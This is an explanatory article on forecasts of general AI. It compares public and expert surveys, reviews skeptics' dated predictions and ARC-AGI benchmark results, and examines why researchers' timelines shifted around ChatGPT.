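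Answers about policy also depend on which position the question proposes. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of people supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked whether they supported it, but 37% opposed it when asked whether they opposed it. Those figures total 108%, so at least eight percentage points came from the wording or from differences between the people who answered each version. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes *acquiescence*. Questions such as "Do you think AI will be able to do X?" also invite it, which may make the public look less skeptical about AI's future than it is.

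In a 2025 Pew report, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said in an interview with Wiblin that the public uses AI for chores but fears it will erode basic human abilities and escape control. People who thought AI would never become powerful would have little reason to fear losing control of it, so the public's pessimism is a poor guide to whether it doubts that powerful AI is coming.

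### Is the public more skeptical than the experts?

The most useful comparisons come from surveys that put the same question to both groups. They point in different directions:

| Survey | Asked in | Question | Public | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | 2017 | Year with a 50% chance that a computer can do most professions | 2039 | 2061 (AI researchers) |
| Walsh | 2017 | Occupations at risk within two decades, out of 70 | 36.5 | 31.1 (AI researchers) |
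| LEAP | 2026 | Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 (experts) |
| Morning Consult and Anthropic | 2026 | Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% (Anthropic staff) |
| Morning Consult and Anthropic | 2026 | AI conducts research on its own by 2027 | 38% | about 90% (Anthropic staff) |

One explanation is that the public gives earlier dates for general AI as an idea than for particular feats. People may find it easy to imagine an intelligent machine, because they have seen many in films, but harder to believe that one will win a Nobel Prize in four years. AIMS fits this pattern, since it didn't define its terms and its respondents gave the earliest dates of all. But Walsh's readers also expected more of AI than researchers did in specific occupations, such as driving and clerical work, so vague questions can't be the whole explanation.

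The comparison groups also differ. Walsh surveyed authors from academic conferences, most of whom had no stake in whether general AI came soon. Anthropic's employees are among the most optimistic people in the industry, so almost any public would look skeptical beside them. But LEAP's experts have more varied backgrounds, and the public's forecast was still seven years later than theirs, which makes it harder to attribute the reversal to Anthropic's staff alone.

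The remaining possibility is that experts changed their minds more than the public did. In 2017, researchers' median date for general AI was in the 2060s, so people could expect it sooner without being very optimistic. By the end of 2024, the researchers ESPAI surveyed gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, only three years after the date Walsh's readers had given for an easier goal. If those readers had kept their date of 2039, their forecast would have gone from much earlier than the researchers' to roughly the same.

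Nobody has followed the same members of the public from 2017 to 2026, so this account remains a guess. Researchers could test it by asking a new sample of Americans Zhang and Dafoe's question in its original wording. In 2018 the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person by 2028. A new survey would show whether Americans still expect this by 2028, now about two years away, or have moved the date back.

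## What have prominent skeptics argued, and who has changed their mind?

Most well-known skeptics have argued about methods rather than dates, so few of their claims can be checked in a particular year. But the psychologist Gary Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks have also published dated predictions and graded them in public. François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a test of an ability he thought language models lacked, and he revised his forecast when AI systems began to pass the test. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter all said in 2023 that they now expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before.

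### Gary Marcus on abstraction and reliability

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has made much the same argument since 2012. Deep learning finds statistical patterns in examples, and he thinks intelligence also needs abstract knowledge, such as what objects are and what people use them for. In a *New Yorker* article that November, he observed that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson used techniques like deep learning as only one part of a complicated mix of methods. The blogger pbokelly (2012) excerpted the article in *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* In later slides for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, Marcus repeated the article's best-known line, that a better ladder "doesn’t necessarily get you to the moon".

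In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten problems with the technique and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) highlighted two of them, its need for enormous amounts of data and its failure to generalize. Marcus also worried that overselling deep learning could bring another "AI winter", a period when disappointed funders abandon the field.

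Marcus's Nautilus essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022) applied the argument to scaling. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models' text prediction improves in a regular pattern as the models grow and train on more data. Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked GPT-3 to continue a story about a thirsty person who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. Marcus also argued that these "scaling laws" are only observed trends, which might end as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

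Marcus's remedy is a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI. A rule-based program given the rule x = y + 2 can find x for any value of y, whereas he thinks neural networks perform poorly on cases unlike their training examples. He cited a 2021 contest in the game *NetHack*, which generates a new dungeon for each playthrough. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by about three to one.

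Scott Alexander gave the most persistent reply. In *My Bet* (2022), he described a cycle in which a company shows off a new model, somebody (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that they need true intelligence, and later models then pass them. In *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, he noted that most of the GPT flaws Marcus had listed soon disappeared. Marcus granted that later models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

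A bet between Alexander and a commenter called Vitor shows how hard this disagreement is to settle. In June 2022 Alexander staked $100 that within three years an image generator would master *compositionality*, the ability to combine the parts of a scene as instructed. Vitor thought this would take something close to general AI. They chose five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. To win, Alexander needed at least one fully correct image out of ten for three of the prompts. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that the best model of June 2022 met none of them. Alexander declared victory in September 2022, but professional graders judged that only one prompt had been met, and in January 2024 they raised the count to two. In June 2025 ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right, and the bet's judge ruled for Alexander.

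In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that 4o had mastered compositionality, since a company can train a model on prompts that have been public for years. He asked 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. These failures are a fair objection to the word "master", but if any remaining failure counts as evidence for his view, no amount of progress could refute it. Marcus addressed this problem by predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

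By 2026 he was arguing that the industry had quietly adopted his remedy. In an interview reported in Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he said that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their language models with conventional programming, and that "everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it". This programming, called a *harness*, passes information to the model and carries out the actions it outputs. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which let outsiders examine a harness of more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an action and the program carries it out.

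This supports Marcus's claim that the best systems are no longer language models alone. But the number of lines of code doesn't show where the ability comes from. An Infobae columnist who builds such systems for companies points out that the expert systems of the 1980s put a specialist's knowledge into rules, while in today's agents the model supplies the knowledge and the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. The columnist also recalls that until 2025 a model left alone in a loop got lost within ten steps. Running an older model inside a new harness could test how much the harness contributes.

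### How Marcus's predictions turned out

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged his seven main forecasts for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money", with OpenAI's o3 reasoning model as a possible exception. The forecasts included a price war, modest profits and no robust cure for *hallucinations* (false statements that a model invents). He acknowledged that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, but it did, at a valuation above $150 billion. He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he feared, and that he had overstated his case in describing 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment.

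He then made 25 predictions for 2025 at three levels of confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Some contradicted claims that others were making at the time, such as Elon Musk's forecast that AI would outsmart any single human by the end of 2025, which the review *2025 in AI predictions* rates "mostly false". Others were nearly certain to succeed, such as the prediction that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue, so the 94% success rate is weak evidence for his theory.

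| Marcus's prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | End of 2025 | Right |
| Hallucinations and reasoning errors persist | End of 2025 | Right |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | End of 2025 | Right |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall (medium confidence) | 2025 | Wrong for OpenAI |
| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part (low confidence) | 2025 | Arguably right |
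| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Failures of compositionality still easy to find | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The cyberattack entry refers to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations. Marcus's financial forecasts have been his least accurate. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, although he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and was seeking a much higher valuation by September, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. He has nevertheless kept his 2023 suggestion that OpenAI could become "the WeWork of AI", as Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI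 Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports, though he gave no date by which it could be proved wrong.

Journalists' opinions of Marcus have changed with the latest product. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) in *Fortune* said the backlash was validating what Marcus had been saying for years. But Marcus's claim was about whether scaling alone leads to general AI, which one launch could neither confirm nor refute.

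A better test is Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if he does, so the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

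Three of the ten tasks are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Because AI must do eight, it could do the other seven and Marcus would still win. His winning could therefore leave the question open, though a loss would be strong evidence against him.

### Rodney Brooks and the scorecard

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, has written mainly about why people predict technology badly. In a 2017 essay on seven common errors, he warned against confusing performance with competence. If a person labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee, we can assume they know what a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. A program may produce the same label without this knowledge. He also thought people extend exponential trends past the point where the trends stop, and badly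 underestimate how long new technology takes to deploy.

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something won't happen, and some give a year by which it will. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that they had "held up pretty well", though he had been slightly too optimistic overall. In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he graded seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 early. That left 19 open, none due before 2030.

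| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Date he gave | Standing in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He claims success, with LLMs in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own account |
| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; he graded the 2028 date early as correct |
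| A robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Graded early as correct |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old understands people | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks deserves credit for making such precise predictions, and he was clearly right about several slow technologies. For example, he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given, so someone who picks late enough dates will nearly always be right, even if the event comes decades later.

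Brooks also graded some of his predictions generously. LLMs are deep neural networks, as he explains, so it is odd to count them as the next big thing *beyond* deep learning. He admits he had no idea in 2018 that the breakthrough would be LLMs, and a year before he graded the prediction he thought it might be a neural-symbolic hybrid of the kind Marcus favors.

His grading of driverless taxis is more questionable. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a service that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco appears to have beaten that date by years. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because remote staff still advise the cars and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions", he explains. Yet he counted services with remote staff when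 he graded his forecast that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. That made the forecast more likely to fail, so he wasn't simply favoring himself, but an independent judge would have used one definition for both forecasts.

The scorecard therefore supports Brooks's claim that deployment is slow, particularly for machines in the physical world. It doesn't yet test his view of general intelligence, because the most relevant predictions, about mice, dogs and six-year-olds, are all still open. In 2025 he added five predictions for the next decade. He expects humanoid robots' hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and the main contest over LLMs to be about mechanisms for constraining them. He and Marcus now agree on LLMs. Brooks attributes the improvement in coding assistants to constraining them, and thinks more training won't necessarily make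 models better.

### Yann LeCun on language models

LeCun argues that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI partly because text alone contains too little about the world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 20 million bytes a second through the eyes. That adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes, around 50 times as much as the model's training text.

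People blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, so intelligence can't depend on the quantity of visual data, although they too learn by touching and moving things. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, though LeCun considers this useful because it gives a learning system something to predict.

His other argument is mathematical. An LLM writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

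P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and agents can run their code to see whether it works. In May 2026, METR found that a model succeeded at 80% of software tasks that take experts about three hours. That is hard to reconcile with the formula unless the error rate per token is tiny or models correct themselves. LeCun's conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but this argument for it has become much weaker.

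One of his specific claims also failed. He told Fridman in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His example was about what a model could learn from text, so those answers count against his claim. His defenders can still say that answering in words is different from knowing how to move things, which robots remain poor at.

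It is too early to judge LeCun's October 2024 prediction that world models would take years, "if not a decade", to produce human-level AI. Even when that time has passed, it may be impossible to tell whether LLMs are a dead end, because future systems will probably combine an LLM with other parts, and both sides could claim to have been right.

### Melanie Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to explain why AI researchers keep being overconfident. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* names four mistaken assumptions:

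- progress on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence;
- what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines;
- a program that has a human-sounding description, such as "reads" or "understands", has the human ability;
- intelligence is all in the brain, so engineers can reproduce it without a body, emotions or a social life.

Mitchell borrowed a joke from Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart to illustrate the first point, that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. She gave no dates and said that nobody knows how far away general AI is, so she made no prediction to grade. But evidence since 2021 bears on each of her points differently.

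The warning about narrow tasks is somewhat less persuasive now. In 2021 she could contrast a Go program with a person, but in 2026 a single model can translate, write software and work on mathematics. A defender of the warning could answer that such a model was trained on nearly everything people have written, so its breadth doesn't prove that it can learn something new.

Her point about easy and hard tasks has held up well. By late 2026 an OpenAI model had reportedly solved several hundred open mathematical problems, but Brooks had seen no robot that could plausibly take a parcel from a van, climb unfamiliar steps and leave it inside the door. He observes that a nine-year-old can do this on the first try if the parcel isn't too heavy.

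The third fallacy has become more important as more people claim that AGI already exists. In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that success on the Turing test is evidence that it does. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, so a high score doesn't establish generality. Mitchell similarly objects that a test called "reading comprehension" may measure something narrower than comprehension.

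Her claim about bodies can't yet be checked. Systems trained mostly on text have done more reasoning than would be possible if a strong version of it were true. A weaker version, that human-like common sense needs physical and social experience, would be refuted only if a system without that experience showed the same common sense in ordinary life.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and use

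Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will change the economy quickly, however capable it becomes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages, each with its own pace: inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to reorganize their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, and adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

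Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are. A model can pass a bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions and is harder to test. A person could accept all of this and still expect AGI in 2030, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt predictions about what would happen next. They don't consider AGI a useful milestone.

Alexander takes the obstacles seriously but thinks AI may reduce them. He calls the delay between capability and widespread use the *diffusion gap*, and gives a 25% chance that it will last less than three years. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that personal computers took about 20 years to spread through the jobs where they were invaluable, while AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. A company that buys computers must also find specialists to install and secure them, but an AI capable of most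 office work could do that job itself. He thinks regulation is the best reason to expect a longer gap, though he notes that it delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

Early evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor on productivity. According to Asianet Newsable, Marcus cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 business decision-makers that found limited gains so far. But Alexander would also expect slow early gains, because he is forecasting what happens after AI can do most knowledge work. In late 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a list of points they agreed on, including that the world would not look normal if AGI in a strong sense were built and deployed within a decade. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such systems are coming, which productivity figures from 2026 can't settle.

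### François Chollet's test

Chollet, who created the programming library Keras before he joined Google, thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that high skill shows little about a system's intelligence if the system got it through enormous practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

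His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, and another to move each object until it hits a wall. The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorizing solutions to the public ones should help little.

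For five years, language models' low scores on François Chollet's ARC benchmark supported his doubts. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that LLMs were a dead end on the way to AGI. He added that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted the remark two years later. Also in 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which offers money for solutions and verifies scores.

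In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, using a great deal of computing power. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or depend on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so a player must discover the goal by experimenting. The score also depends on how many moves an AI system needs compared with people.

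| Test | When | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | 87.5% (o3 preview) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | 45% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | 85% (the same system, updated) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95% (OpenAI's own table) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard harness) |

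The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, while the final ARC-AGI-2 score is one that OpenAI (September 2026) published in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Much of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came from systems that propose a rule, check it against the example pairs and try again, instead of answering at once. Developers built such loops around models and also trained the models to reason this way. Familiarity with the test probably helped too. ARC Prize reported in its analysis of 2025 that Gemini 3 used the test's standard code for colors in its reasoning without being told what the numbers stood for. Its training data must have included ARC material, which weakens the claim that the format was new to the model but doesn't show that the data included the hidden puzzles.

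Models can also reach correct answers through unintended rules. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rules they had used on ConceptARC, a simpler set of such puzzles. When the grids were presented as text, o3 was about as accurate as people, but its rules relied more often than theirs on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for colors. High scores may therefore overstate how much models reason like people.

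Chollet revised his view in response to the results. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough because it could adapt to tasks it had not seen, and in 2025 he told Patel that his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from about ten years to five. He did not take back his criticism of earlier LLMs. He said o3 succeeded because it searched through possible lines of reasoning, which GPT-4o did not do. Afifi-Sabet's 2026 article is out of date both in presenting his "steadfast belief" that LLMs bring us no closer to AGI and in describing every model as far from passing the tests.

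### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported two scores and did not claim that Astra is AGI. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The two scores are from the same day and differ by 37 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on the software around the model. Marcus could count that in his favor, though people also play better when they take notes.

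The more basic reason is that Chollet designed the tests to expose something AI lacks. A system that fails a puzzle ordinary people find easy is not yet general, but passing shows only that it no longer has that particular weakness. In 2024 he proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, when AI saturates one test, researchers should look for another.

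Critics call this moving the goalposts. The complaint is only partly fair, because Chollet announced the standard before the latest results and people could do each new test. People can still find gaps between humans and AI, but each has closed faster than the one before. It took five years for a system to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and eleven months on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the best comparable score rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in under six months.

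### Who moved in 2023

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, had never doubted deep learning. Nautilus quotes him as saying in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and in 2020 that it would "be able to do everything". He had been skeptical only about how soon machines would surpass general human intelligence. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He then estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

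Hinton compared language models with the brain. The largest models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 could supply far more facts than any person. Hinton inferred that artificial networks may have a better way of learning than the brain does. Identical copies of a digital model can also train on different material and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do. However, GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than any human has read, so its store of facts doesn't show that it learns more efficiently, and by Chollet's definition it might be less intelligent than a child.

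Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. In July 2023, he told the US Senate that it could come within two decades and possibly within a few years. Using ChatGPT had changed his mind. He still thought such models lacked deliberate reasoning, which he had worked on for years, but the remaining gap looked much smaller to him once a machine had mastered language. The reasoning models that appeared in 2024 fit his account, although they don't show how much else is missing.

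Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind the most. He had always thought that machines could match people in principle, but that this was so far off, perhaps centuries, that he didn't need to worry about it. As late as June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless, noting that it gave a time when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel. A year later he said in an interview that AI might soon eclipse people and that his core beliefs were collapsing. Computers had achieved one thing after another that he had thought was out of reach. He was particularly disturbed that networks that pass signals in only one direction could appear to think, because he had spent his career arguing that minds depend on loops.

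Hofstadter's change of mind was more gradual than it seems. In a 2019 book, his former doctoral student Mitchell describes him telling a 2014 meeting at Google that AI's progress terrified him. He feared that human creativity would turn out to be a set of shallow tricks. In 2023 he was still criticizing GPT-4's writing, though he expected its successors to surpass him.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, put AGI about ten years away in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said the agents of the time couldn't keep learning after their training, handled computers poorly and were "cognitively lacking". News headlines described him as a new skeptic, but he objected that a decade was very optimistic by any standard except the prevailing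 hype.

His opinion of coding agents changed within months. That December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026 he wrote that agents now produced about 80% of his code, whereas he had recently written about 80% of it himself. He did not give a new date for AGI in either remark. Coding agents had improved quickly, but he had listed continual learning as a separate missing ability, so he could keep his estimate without contradicting himself.

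### Why famous converts prove little

Lists of converts omit people who didn't change their minds, and journalists have more reason to report a pioneer's alarm than a pioneer's unchanged opinion. Suppose that in one year, 3% of a field's 20,000 researchers come to expect general AI much sooner than they did before, and another 3% come to expect it much later. The average forecast may hardly change, but anyone could compile an impressive list from the 600 converts in either group.

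The three people who changed their minds in 2023 are not independent sources of evidence. Hinton and Bengio had worked on the same ideas for decades, and all three were reacting to the same few language models. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and knew the same evidence, drew the opposite conclusion. Expertise doesn't settle the matter, since Hinton's earlier forecast about radiologists had failed. Nautilus reported in 2022 that no radiologist had lost their job to a machine.

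Some prominent researchers have also moved the other way. In late 2025 Marcus pointed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, who had both voiced doubts about the prevailing approach. They were criticizing methods rather than predicting that general AI was far off, and Sutskever still thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away, the same range Hinton had given in 2023.

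## What caused opinions to move?

New evidence of what AI can do is probably the main reason researchers now expect general AI sooner. Their predicted dates hardly changed for six years, then moved much closer in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for individual language tasks moved more than those for games and robots. But ChatGPT also brought publicity, investment and public warnings, and the surveys are too far apart in time to show how much each contributed.

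### What each explanation predicts

People may have changed their minds because they saw AI systems do things they had not expected. They may have compared results with their own earlier forecasts and found that AI had passed milestones sooner than they predicted. They may also have absorbed the opinions of colleagues and journalists. Or "general AI" may have come to mean something easier to achieve.

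| Explanation | When dates should move | Which answers should move |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence of capability | Soon after a system surprises people | Those closest to what the new system can do |
| Milestones met early | After several tasks arrive ahead of forecast | General-AI dates of people who also revised their task dates |
| Colleagues and the press | When the subject fills the news | Almost everything, including fears if the news is about danger |
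| A changed idea of general AI | When a popular product changes what people picture | Answers to undefined questions more than to defined ones |

Evidence of capability should move a forecast only as far as it surprises the forecaster. Take an invented researcher who gives a 25% chance that general AI will arrive by 2045. She thinks that a chatbot as good as ChatGPT has a 60% chance of appearing by 2023 if general AI is that close, and a 20% chance if it is further off. When the chatbot appears, her probability becomes:

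(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20) = 0.50

Suppose she had thought a champion Go program almost equally likely in both cases, at 50% and 45%. Its arrival would raise her forecast only from 25% to 27%. So an impressive result can reasonably leave a forecast almost unchanged. But anyone can pick such numbers afterwards to explain any reaction, which is why the other predictions in the table matter.

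### AlphaGo and GPT-3

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. AI Impacts collected responses to the first ESPAI after the match, between May 3 and June 28, according to Zhang and colleagues. The survey's forecast of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) therefore already included any effect of the match. The only large earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, used an easier definition of HLMI and different kinds of respondents, so nobody can say whether AlphaGo changed researchers' forecasts.

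GPT-3 is a better test because OpenAI published it in 2020, between the first two rounds. By summer 2022 the HLMI date had moved one year. Either GPT-3 did not surprise researchers much, or other developments disappointed them enough to cancel its effect.

Researchers had revised some narrower forecasts before GPT-3 appeared. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 tasks. The date by which AI would have an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, was 29 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. Respondents in 2019 were asked when somebody would achieve a task and make the result public, while those in 2016 were asked only when it would be feasible. Since the 2019 condition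 was stricter, the earlier dates probably reflect a real change of opinion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the change for fiction.

Yet the predicted date for general AI stayed at about 2060. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the dates people gave for tasks and for human-level AI. That counts against the idea that researchers base their predictions for general AI on the milestones they see reached, although each person answered questions about only three tasks, too few to reveal a weak connection.

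In ESPAI's own comparison, however, 15 of the same 18 tasks had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The results conflict partly because the two teams combined answers differently, and partly because respondents could only give future dates. Researchers in 2016 gave AI an even chance of beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, and anyone who answered in 2022 had to give a later year. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. The later dates are therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more doubtful.

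### The fourteen months around ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, both between the two ESPAI rounds over which the HLMI date moved 13 years. ChatGPT was the most conspicuous event in that interval, so it is a plausible cause of the shift.

ChatGPT's release wasn't the only notable event between the two surveys. AI Impacts called the period "an eventful fourteen months", and Grace and colleagues also list two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious attempts by governments to regulate it. We can't tell from two surveys in which month opinion changed. There was also no comparable group of researchers who spent the year without hearing of ChatGPT, so we don't know when they would have predicted general AI would arrive.

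On Metaculus, where people can change their forecasts daily, roughly three-quarters of the shift on the stricter question about general AI happened before ChatGPT came out. The median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2040 in October 2022, a month before the release, and then to 2031. ChatGPT may explain why researchers changed their dates when they did, but it can't explain the shift on Metaculus that began two years earlier.

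Metaculus users and AI researchers had access to much the same published research. Yet in the summer of 2022, when the Metaculus date was already falling quickly, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts still said 2060. One possible reason is that Metaculus users follow the whole field, whereas, as 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without thinking much about broad trends. ChatGPT then gave every specialist free access to a general-purpose system. On this account, researchers responded to capabilities that had partly existed for some time, once they could try them for themselves. 80,000 Hours similarly says that the experts were "just as surprised as everyone else".

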